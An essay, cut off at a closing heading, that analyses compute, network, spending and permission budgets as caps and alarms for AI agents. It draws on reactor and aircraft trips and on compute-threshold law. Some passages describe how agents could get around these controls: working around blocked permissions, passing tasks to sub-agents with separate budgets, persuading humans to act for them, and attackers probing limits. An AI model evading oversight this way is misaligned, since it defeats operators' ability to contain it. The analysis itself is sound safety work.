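# Compute, network, spending and permission budgets as measurable proxies for AI risk

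## What are resource budgets for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools over many steps. A resource budget caps how much of a metered resource the agent may use in a task or a period, such as the amount of text it processes, the dollars it spends, or the gigabytes it sends out. Companies set these budgets mainly to control costs. Some researchers and engineers also propose them as safety measures that would limit the harm an agent can do or stop it automatically when something has gone wrong. The proposals cover computation, outgoing network traffic, money, the accounts an agent creates, and its access to files and systems.

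### One bug fix, five meters

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a booking program that crashes on 29 February. The agent runs on a server that the developer's company rents. It reads the bug report, searches the code, changes four lines in the file that handles dates and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it installs a missing package, edits the code again, reruns the tests and sends the change to the company's code-hosting service for a colleague to review. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In this loop, the model proposes a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

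The model's provider measures an agent's compute in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, while the server's operating system measures it in processor time. Long jobs use a lot of both. Runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026). *Agent Contracts* (2026), a formal framework for agents with bounded resources, points out that nobody knows how many tokens a model call has used until it returns, so a check between calls can find that the agent has already exceeded its limit. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for building agents, offers a partial remedy. Before each call, the toolkit lowers the maximum length of the model's reply to the number of tokens left in the budget.

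Fetching the package and submitting the change both create egress, the network term for traffic that leaves a system. A gateway at the server's edge can record the destination and size of every transfer, and it can also block transfers. In the arrangement Brooker describes, the agent's environment allows network packets to go only to a single gateway. The gateway can apply an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions, and refuse everything not on it. For the date bug, the allowlist must include the package index and the code host.

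Spending is measured in the providers' billing systems, outside the agent. The *Concordat* toolkit counts tokens and tool calls itself but has no model prices, so the application has to report the dollars. The dollar limit was also the one that failed. Version 0.0.3 ignored an exhausted dollar budget, an error the next version corrected. A coding agent's spending is largely its compute use multiplied by a price. An agent with a payment tool differs because each purchase or refund moves money to somebody outside the company.

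Fixing the date bug requires no new accounts, but the agent might register with an outside testing service, add a user to the server, or start a second agent to look at the failing tests. No single meter covers all of these. The company can count users on its own server and agents that its own software launches, but the outside service holds the reliable record of any sign-up there. Accounts are also easy to leave out of a budget. For example, Qi, Li and colleagues' (2026) survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, defines an agent's budget as limits on tokens, latency, money and energy.

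A permission budget is a list of grants. The company decides before the task starts which files the agent can open and which commands it can run. Unlike tokens and dollars, these permissions don't run down as the agent works, and they stay the same until somebody grants more. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a component that holds lists of allowed file paths, commands and internet domains, and checks each tool call against them before the call runs. The usual rule for filling in such lists is least privilege, which means a program gets only the access its task needs. An agent fixing the date bug needs the code repository and the test runner, but not the customer database, even if the server can reach it.

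### Caps, alarms and residual harm

Say the company allows $20 for the bug fix. It could enforce that figure with a cap, a limit outside the agent that blocks any action that would take the total above $20. Or it could set an alarm, which alerts a person or pauses the work when spending crosses a threshold but doesn't prevent the spending up to that point. Yu's token budget combines the two, with a warning at one threshold and refusal above a limit.

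A control that acts automatically is not necessarily a cap. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, cites Amazon's documentation on withdrawing access to its model service once an account breaches a budget threshold. No person has to act, but access is withdrawn only after the breach, so this is an alarm that triggers a shutoff, not a cap.

Neither device restricts what the agent does with the first $19.99. An agent with write access to a live database can delete it with one short command, using very few tokens. The residual harm of a limit is the worst harm an agent can still do without crossing it. This depends as much on what is being limited as on how low the limit is. Brooker gives the example of an agent that issues refunds for a shop. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the refunds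 can't total more than the value of the shop's orders, whatever anyone writes in a prompt. His sample policy code checks only that each refund is below 500. That rule alone would allow a thousand refunds of 499, or 499,000 in total.

In most safety proposals, the budget is also a proxy for harm, meaning that people measure it because they cannot measure harm directly or in time.

### Why meters appeal to safety researchers

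Harm is hard to measure. Whether deleting a folder of test data was harmful depends on whether anyone kept a copy, and a password leaked today may not cause damage until next month. Researchers have tried to score an agent's impact on its surroundings directly, for instance by asking which states of the world people can still reach after it has acted. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that these scores require observing the environment's state, which is possible in simple simulated worlds but not in open-ended ones. Actions are easier to measure because developers fix the set of possible actions when they build the agent, and the agent can observe each one it takes.

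A meter also requires no judgement of the agent's intentions. Osogami repeats a common worry that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over. A byte counter gives the same reading for the same traffic, whatever the agent intends. An exact rule enforced outside the agent also still applies after a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email to redirect an agent that reads it.

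Resource budgets are also convenient because agents are expensive to run, so their usage is already metered. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays an anecdote about one student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget, and describes providers' usage limits as a quick but naive fix for overspending. Safety proposals reuse this metering, which makes them easy to adopt, but nobody chose the metered quantities because they track harm.

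### Budgets as safety specifications

Guaranteed-safe AI is the most demanding setting in which a budget might be used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes this family of approaches, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A mathematical safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. "Do no harm" is a poor specification because "harm" is too vague to formalise. Measurable proxies are easier to specify, but they tend to fail once a system optimises against them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

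A budget is a candidate specification because it is easy to state and check. Proving that a run uses at most two million tokens requires a world model hardly richer than a counter, so it would be far easier than proving that the run damages nobody's business, which requires a model of the business. But a proof of the token limit would be evidence about damage only if token use is linked to damage, which the proof does not establish.

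### Who has proposed budgets as safety limits

The idea of resource budgets is older than language-model agents. Steve Omohundro's slides *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011) list "Program will only use specified resources" among the properties that designers should prove formally, along with running only on specified hardware and shutting down reliably in specified conditions. He singled out resources because of a theory of motivation. *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* argues that designers have an incentive to build approximately rational systems, and that rational systems have drives towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency. More computers or money help with almost any goal. A provable limit on resources would therefore cut off the means to further harm, which is a stronger reason for metering them than a correlation between heavy use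 and trouble.

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, added a fallback that resembles an automatic trip. Systems should shut themselves down if any environmental parameter leaves tightly specified bounds. He also warned that a proof is only as reliable as the model it uses, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for situations in which the model does not match physical reality.

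Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classed such measures as capability control, which restricts what an AI can do rather than shaping its goals. The EA Forum's entry on capability control lists boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Resource caps fit under boxing and stunting, and alarms are a kind of tripwire. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, remarks that these methods seem only to stall a superintelligence.

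By 2023 the proposals had become more technical. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed secure hardware that checks a formal rule before allowing an action. It suggested starting with properties that people can specify precisely, such as "no access to this computer without valid credentials", before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". That December, OpenAI's white paper *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* applied similar ideas to commercial agents. It recommended barring some actions entirely, to bound an agent's "operational envelope", and making agents time out periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them. It also noted that an agent barred from an action but allowed to send email might persuade a person to take the action instead. To prevent such evasion it recommended strong network controls, but warned that current sandboxes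 (sealed environments for running untrusted software) might not contain highly capable agents.

Two papers from 2025 propose that regulators limit AI agents. Osogami would restrict how many actions an agent takes in a row without a human. He reasons that single actions are harmless in normal conditions and that a few together differ little from one, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators may treat sequences of T actions as low-risk and permit them. The limit then rises one action at a time as evidence comes in. However, somebody must establish that the risk is very low at each length, and a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of this when catastrophes are rare. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further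 and proposes ceilings on an agent's measured "agency", similar to emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material.

The 2026 literature reads more like operations manuals. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, states that budgets are "not only a cost-control device", since they also set a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. It budgets tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a rule-breaking change to the system. For n tool calls with costs c₁ to cₙ, the plan must satisfy c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B, where B is the tool budget, and similar sums apply to tokens and time. A machine can read the first three quantities from a log, but somebody has to estimate the risk, which is what the operator actually cares about.

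Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats runaway resource use as a symptom of a gap in computing, where operating systems limit a running program from outside but nothing connects what the program consumes to the value of its goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, and asks deploying organisations to set thresholds for interventions ranging from throttling to isolation to full termination. It also asks whoever controls the environment to reverse the agent's effects where necessary, because halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

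Few developers seem to enforce such budgets in practice. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, found that 3 of 35 developers cut agents off when a task ran past its expected time or budget, while 9 of 35 controlled which data and tools an agent could reach. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that quotas on tokens, runtime and calls to other software keep services available but lower the quality of the output and need careful tuning.

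Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in January 2026, makes the least hedged case for external limits. He argues that people want agents because they are flexible enough to find routes nobody planned, and that this flexibility also prevents training or careful instructions from guaranteeing their behaviour, however much those help an agent succeed. But a model can affect the world only through tools, so a deterministic layer that controls the tools controls everything the agent can do, and people can reason exactly about that layer. Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest version of this argument, which is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

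This is a good argument for caps in general, but less clearly one for caps on tokens or bytes. The refund example works well because the rule limits what the shop could lose. Few of the quantities that are already metered measure potential losses so directly.

### Two claims to test

Proposals for resource budgets often conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that a cap, as long as it holds, keeps harm below some figure, whatever the agent is trying to do. Testing this claim means finding out how much harm an agent can still do within the cap. How often well-behaved agents reach the cap is irrelevant to this claim, though it matters to the people whose work is interrupted.

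The other claim is that crossing the limit signals danger, so an automatic stop at that point is justified. The tests of this claim are the detection rate, the share of harmful cases in which the agent crosses the limit, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it does. A quantity used this way is called a trip variable. The value that triggers the protective action is the trip limit, which designers set below the value at which they expect damage, as they do for reactors and aircraft.

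A resource limit can reduce the harm an agent can do without resource use being a good warning sign, and vice versa. If a company blocks all outbound traffic from the server where an agent fixes bugs, it limits what the agent can leak over the network, but the first blocked connection will probably be a request for a missing package rather than an attempted leak. A sudden jump in token use might be a decent sign that an agent is stuck or that someone has hijacked it, but a token cap would do little to limit the harm an agent could cause, since a command that deletes a database uses almost no tokens.

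## What makes a quantity fit to trigger an automatic stop?

Engineers relied on automatic trips long before anyone proposed them for AI agents. Nuclear reactors and aircraft are useful cases because engineers understand the physics, and regulators and accident investigators have documented in detail how the trips work and fail.

### Coolant pressure in a reactor

In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel, and high pressure stops the water from boiling. If the pressure climbs too far, a pipe can burst. The fuel then loses its cooling and may release radioactive material.

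US rule 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) requires safety limits on variables like this one. These limits protect the physical barriers that hold the radioactive material in. An operator who exceeds one must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives permission. The rule also covers the trip limit, the setting at which an automatic device acts. The operator must set it low enough for the device to correct the problem before the pressure exceeds the safety limit.

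NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a template for the limits in plant licences, gives typical values for Westinghouse-designed reactors. The safety limit is 2,735 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and the trip limit is 2,385 psig. Most of the other values below come from NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. The test pressure comes from Salem Study System's *Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft guide to one plant. It puts the safety limit at 110% of the system's design pressure and the test pressure at 125%.

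| Pressure (psig) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,260 | Sprays of cooler water start to bring the pressure down |
| 2,335 | Relief valves let out steam |
| 2,385 | The automatic trip shuts the reactor down |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |
| 3,107 | Engineers tested the system at this pressure |

The 350 psi between the trip limit and the safety limit leaves room for delay and instrument error. The pressure keeps rising for a moment after it crosses the trip limit, because the electronics and the shutdown take time. Analysts simulate the worst accidents to find the highest pressure at which the protection can start and still keep the pressure below the safety limit. The engineering society ISA (2000) calls this the analytical limit. The trip limit has to be lower than the analytical limit, in case the instrument reads low.

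In simplified form, let L be the safety limit, v the fastest rise in pressure, t the delay and e the largest plausible instrument error. The trip limit T must satisfy

T ≤ L − vt − e.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the pressure could rise by 80 psi per second for two seconds after crossing T, and that the instrument could read 40 psi low. Then T could be at most 2,735 − 160 − 40 = 2,535 psig.

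Engineers put a lot of work into e. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard under which the allowance for random error must cover 95% of errors, with 95% confidence. Engineers even debate how to treat slow drift in an instrument. If the manufacturer quotes a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range per six months and technicians recalibrate it every 24 months, the total could be 1% if the drift always goes the same way, or 0.5% if the four periods are independent. On a range of 800 psi, that is a difference of 4 psi. The NRC considers such details because allowances that were too small have caused operational problems. Plants also have to test how quickly the trip responds, typically every 18 months.

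The trip activates when at least two of four pressure transmitters read above 2,385, so one faulty transmitter can neither shut the reactor down nor prevent a shutdown. Operators can't block the trip. They can adjust the control system's target pressure with a knob, but this doesn't change the trip limit, because isolation amplifiers separate the protection circuits from the control circuits. The separation is incomplete because both sets of circuits use the same four transmitters.

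### Angle of attack in an aircraft

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, roughly 15 degrees on many wings. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops and the aircraft stalls.

Pilots often guard against stalls by watching their airspeed, but an aircraft can stall at any airspeed. The lift a wing produces is ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing's area and C a coefficient that depends mainly on the angle of attack. If the wing has to support n times the aircraft's weight W, the lowest speed at which it can do so is

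V = √(2nW / ρSCₘₐₓ),

where Cₘₐₓ is the coefficient at the critical angle. In a level turn at a 60-degree bank, n is 2, so the aircraft stalls at a speed 41% higher than in straight flight. The critical angle hardly changes, although flaps, ice and very high speeds do shift it. A low-airspeed alarm that works well in straight flight can therefore stay silent in a steep turn. Low airspeed correlates with stalling, but exceeding the critical angle is what a stall consists of.

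Even a well-chosen quantity is dangerous as a trigger if the reading is wrong and the protective action is strong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS reacted to another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Without MCAS, the bad readings would have given both crews confusing warnings but would not have moved the tail.

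Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and only as far as the pilots can overcome. The first change improves the measurement, while the other two limit the damage when the measurement is still wrong.

### Trips on a learned controller

The closest aviation parallel to an AI agent is a neural network flying a jet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a network steers an aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. The test would use either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet operated by Calspan. Proving such a controller safe by testing alone might take hundreds of billions of hours, so the design relies on protection outside the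 controller.

Both jets confine experiments to part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the aircraft can handle. If the experimental controller exceeds a limit on a variable such as angle of attack, sideslip, load factor or airspeed, the system switches it off and gives a safety pilot control of the aircraft with its normal handling. Nobody has to understand why the controller exceeded the limit for this to work. The limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, so the pilot has room to recover.

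The design also includes a filter between the network and the controls, to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces any command that would break a constraint with the closest safe command. It does this by minimising ‖u − u*‖² over the safe commands u, where u* is the network's original command.

This filter has to use both the wingman's distance from the lead aircraft and its closing speed. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a wingman can be at an acceptable distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision. If it approaches at 100 feet per second and can slow by 10 feet per second each second, it needs 100² / (2 × 10) = 500 feet to stop closing. The filter also has to intervene while the wingman can still avoid a collision.

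### Which conditions do software agents meet?

Coolant pressure and angle of attack work as trip variables because they meet five conditions:

- Too much of the quantity causes damage, by a path that engineers understand.
- Engineers know roughly where damage begins.
- The measurement is independent of the thing it is supposed to control.
- The trip leaves enough time to prevent the damage.
- Stopping is itself safe.

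Token use doesn't itself cause harm, though heavy use may accompany trouble, as low airspeed accompanies a stall. An agent that reads a million tokens of documentation harms nobody. The reactor limits, by contrast, are tied to harm. The NRC explains the pressure limit, and the limits that keep the fuel from overheating, by the radiation dose that people outside the plant would receive.

Automatic stops for agents that run physical equipment can use the same variables that trip the equipment's own shutdowns. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories run by AI, defines a laboratory's safe states through limits on variables such as temperature, pressure and robot arm position. It checks these physical limits because a command can be valid code and still start a runaway reaction. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*,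 give similar advice based on agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend that the control software or the tools, never the agent, enforce the physical limits, and that the agent's command rate also be limited. A command-rate limit is a resource budget in the sense used here, but it only supplements the physical limits.

For an ordinary software agent, nobody knows a token count at which damage begins, and there may not be one. Engineers could test a reactor's pipes above the safety limit and see that they held. A comparable test for agents would need many harmful runs and a record of how many tokens each had used when it went wrong. Even then the answer would depend on the task, since a large code migration can legitimately use a hundred times as many tokens as a small bug fix. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that the boundary of safe operation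 is typically uncertain for AI systems in open environments, because designers can't list all the conditions such a system will meet, and those conditions change.

Budgets for agents do much better on independent measurement. A provider's billing system and a gateway's byte counter run outside the agent, which can't alter them unless it gets access to the machines they run on. But a meter outside the agent can still be a single point of failure, like the sensor that fed MCAS. The *Concordat* toolkit's dollar limit, for instance, depends entirely on the figures the application reports. Two meters run by different companies would be closer to the reactor's arrangement.

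An alarm leaves more time to act when harm accumulates gradually. If an agent is issuing a thousand wrong refunds, an alarm after the tenth prevents most of the loss, but an alarm after it has deleted a database is too late. A cap that checks each action before it happens avoids this problem, though delays in metering and stopping can let some actions through.

Stopping is usually safe for an agent that drafts text or edits code for later review, but it may not be for one halfway through moving customer records from one database to another. The eCFR has a separate rule for nuclear fuel reprocessing plants, whose operators don't have to shut down after exceeding a safety limit if shutting down would reduce the safety margin further. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, which is why the research jets have a safety pilot.

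*Safe-SDL* handles interrupted work by treating each laboratory operation like a database transaction. The system simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the final state. If a step fails, it aborts and rolls back. This also works for software if the action is reversible. Handing over to a person is less reliable. Rueß and Burton note that an emergency braking system has to act faster than a human driver could. An agent can likewise finish something harmful before anyone has read the alert. A reviewer with forty other alerts to read is also in a much worse position to take over than a safety pilot who has been watching the flight.

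A typical token or byte meter can meet the condition on independence, and often those on time and safe stopping, but it lacks a causal path to damage and a known threshold. An agent's payments do have a causal path to damage, since the money paid out may itself be the loss.

### A bound and a warning, stated formally

Let R be the amount of a resource that an agent uses in a session, and H the harm it does in that session. The claim that a limit bounds the worst damage is then

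H ≤ g(R) for every session that could occur,

where g is some function that never decreases. If a cap keeps R at or below c, harm can't exceed g(c). A single counterexample refutes the claim.

Such a bound can be true but useless. If an agent can only make payments, R is the total it pays out, and the only harm is the money lost, then g(R) = R and halving the cap halves the worst loss. But when an agent can delete a live database with a few dozen tokens, lowering a token cap from two million to one million doesn't reduce the worst case.

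The claim that crossing a limit signals danger is statistical. Call a session harmful if its harm exceeds some level h. A limit c gives a warning if

P(H > h | R > c) > P(H > h | R ≤ c).

In words, harm is likelier in sessions that cross the limit than in sessions that don't. Let p be the share of all sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are true is

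q = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

This is larger than p exactly when d is larger than f, so any limit that harmful sessions cross more often than harmless ones counts as a warning. That standard is very low, since a limit that catches 2% of harmful sessions and interrupts 1% of harmless ones meets it.

How much a warning tells us also depends on the sessions it covers. A token limit might be informative for agents that fix small bugs but useless for agents that do literature reviews. If the mix of tasks changes, d and f change too, even if the limit stays the same.

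### Nine true alarms in a thousand

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions and 10 of them are harmful. Its alarm detects 90% of harmful sessions and goes off by mistake in 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions, but also goes off in about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct.

Better detection barely helps. If the alarm caught all 10 harmful sessions, about 1% of alarms would be true. The false alarms are the problem, because there are so many more harmless sessions to produce them. For half of all alarms to be true, the number of false alarms must equal the number of true ones:

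999,990 × f = 9, so f ≈ 0.000009.

That is about 9 false alarms per million harmless sessions, or 111 times fewer than the company has now.

Combining alarms could in principle achieve this. Suppose the company has two alarms with the same 90% and 0.1% rates, and stops a session only when both go off. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 81% of harmful sessions and interrupts one harmless session in a million, which gives about 8 true alarms for every false one. The reactor's two-out-of-four rule relies on similar arithmetic. But tokens, dollars and running time rise together in a long, harmless job. If two alarms always go off in the same harmless sessions, requiring both removes no false alarms.

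It's also hard to verify that an alarm is this good. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 9 in a million, the company would need about 330,000 harmless sessions without a single alarm. A large company could collect those, but harmful sessions are scarcer. If the alarm has been tested on only 10 harmful sessions and caught 9, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 99.7%. Reactor engineers can check their instruments much more easily, because they can repeat bench tests as often as they like. If the errors in 59 independent readings all fall within the allowance for instrument error, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the allowance covers at least 95% of errors.

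This result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 sessions in a million are harmful. If 1% were harmful, as might happen during an attack on the company's agents, about 90% of the same alarm's alerts would be correct. An alarm that is nearly useless on an ordinary day can therefore be very informative when there are other reasons to expect trouble.

### Goodhart's law

Everything so far assumes that the detection rate stays the same once people start using the alarm, but Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt this. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

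Suppose 9 of 10 harmful sessions use more than two million tokens because the agent runs into a blocked permission and tries one workaround after another. The company sets an alarm at two million tokens and trains the agent to avoid setting it off. The agent could use fewer tokens by giving up when it meets a blocked permission, which is what the company wants. But it could also get better at finding workarounds quickly, or pass part of the job to a second agent with its own budget. The training rewards all of these equally. If there are still 10 harmful sessions, but 8 of the 9 that used to trigger the alarm now stay below two million tokens, the detection rate falls from 90% to 10%. With the false alarm rate unchanged, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is true.

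Even if an agent doesn't know about the alarm or want to evade it, developers who are tired of interruptions might rewrite their prompts until the alarms stop, and attackers can learn the limit by trial and error.

A true bound still holds under this kind of pressure because it covers every possible session, including those that training or an attacker selects, but optimisation can push harm up towards the bound. If mistaken payments cost a company $5 per session on average under a cap of $500, an attacker who takes over the agent will try to get the whole $500. The company should therefore plan for g(c), which it can't estimate well from past averages. If the agent can cause losses without using the metered resource, H ≤ g(R) was never a true bound, and optimisation may lead to those losses.

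Optimising against a limit is fine when the limit is on the thing that causes the damage. Hobbs and colleagues propose ending a training episode whenever the simulated aircraft crosses a safety trip, so that the neural network learns to avoid the trips. They can do this because a wing cannot stall below its critical angle of attack, whatever the network learns. The network might still learn to exploit an error in the simulation.

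### When a weak alarm is still worth having

I think alarms can be useful even when the harms they detect are rare, as kitchen smoke detectors are, although the base-rate calculation is sometimes taken to show otherwise.

Waving a towel for a minute after a false smoke alarm is a small burden compared with losing the house, which a missed fire could cause. Whether an alarm is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes to respond compared with the harm that the response prevents.

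Let C be the cost of one pause, L the loss from one harmful session, and s the chance that a pause prevents the loss. Pausing at every alarm pays off on average if

q × s × L > C.

For the company with 1,009 alarms, 9 of them true, suppose each pause costs $20 of a reviewer's time, a harmful session costs $100,000, and reviewers recognise half of the harmful sessions in time. The pauses cost 1,009 × $20 = $20,180 and prevent 9 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000 in losses, so the system is well worth having even though more than 99% of its alarms are false.

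Suppose instead that the company terminates each session automatically, which destroys work worth $2,000 on average. Termination needs no reviewer, so it could prevent all nine losses, worth $900,000. But terminating all 1,009 sessions would cost about $2 million. The alarm therefore justifies a pause but not automatic termination, which would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $890 per session.

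The case for cheap pauses is weakest in its reliance on reviewers, because people who see more than a hundred false alarms for every true one tend to start approving everything. In this example, the pauses break even if reviewers recognise just 2.2% of the harmful sessions, but reviewers would have to recognise 45% if losses were $5,000 instead of $100,000. The calculation also assumes that the pause comes before the damage and that nobody has optimised the agent to avoid triggering the alarm.

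Reactor designers reserve more disruptive responses for higher pressures. The sprays start only 25 psi above normal pressure and disrupt operation very little. According to the NRC, the relief valves are meant to keep the pressure below the trip limit to avoid an unnecessary shutdown. A company could similarly check with the user at a low threshold, pause the agent at a higher one, and terminate it only at a level that harmless sessions almost never reach.

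## Does an agent's compute use predict harm?

In discussions of AI risk, "compute" can mean training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to create a model, or run-time compute, the number performed while an agent works. Governments have set thresholds for training compute, while budgets in agent software limit run-time compute. Both raise the question of whether the number of operations can serve as a proxy for danger, but researchers have debated it mostly for training compute.

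### Training thresholds in law

The legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chips one week. They estimate that renting the hardware costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

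The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against attackers and report serious incidents. The article took effect in August 2025. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the rules would become enforceable in August 2026 and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

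In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure together with a revenue threshold, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the consultancy KPMG. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's closely, according to the privacy association IAPP. Illinois passed a similar law in July, which also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

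These laws use compute to decide who has to disclose and assess risks. They don't shut anything down when a developer passes the threshold.

### A filter, but not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler's case for the thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A cloud provider can check the compute figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Developers can't easily evade the rules by using less compute, because the same methods with less compute produce a less capable model. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford that much compute.

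Training compute predicts risk only loosely. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. But some abilities appear to jump suddenly, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each link in this chain had a correlation of 0.8 and that compute affected risk only through the chain. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

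Heim and Koessler therefore want the thresholds used only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Crude measures should trigger light requirements, and more burdensome ones should wait for better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

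Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend the thresholds on the grounds that the main consequence of requiring a developer to register a harmless model is unnecessary paperwork. They are more cautious about using compute to restrict what developers may deploy, although they accept that it may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems properly. When most alarms are false, the same reasoning justifies a pause that causes little disruption, but not automatic termination.

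Hooker (2024) is much more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointing out that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Some risks, such as toxic output and leaks of memorised private data, do grow with scale, but they already appear in models far below the thresholds. She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so comparing models by size alone can overstate how badly compute predicts ability.

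Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves with each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler respond that she misrepresents the laws, which mostly use compute only to trigger further scrutiny. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept much of her criticism. They conclude that training compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it ignores how companies distribute models and how people use them. They advise against using compute alone and say it may work best as an initial filter, if governments use it at all.

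*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds for pausing development. It argues that tests for dangerous abilities can't detect failures nobody has thought of, and that a pause has to come before a model gets out of control. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't give us a way to choose the threshold. Nobody has identified a limit for training compute comparable to the pressure limit of a reactor's pipes.

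A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, in both directions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, so regulators will have many more models to examine. Better methods will also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways to stay below a threshold, such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

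Training compute doesn't help a company decide whether to stop an agent. It is the same for every session with a given model, so a threshold would flag either all of that model's sessions or none of them.

### Running a harmful campaign takes little compute

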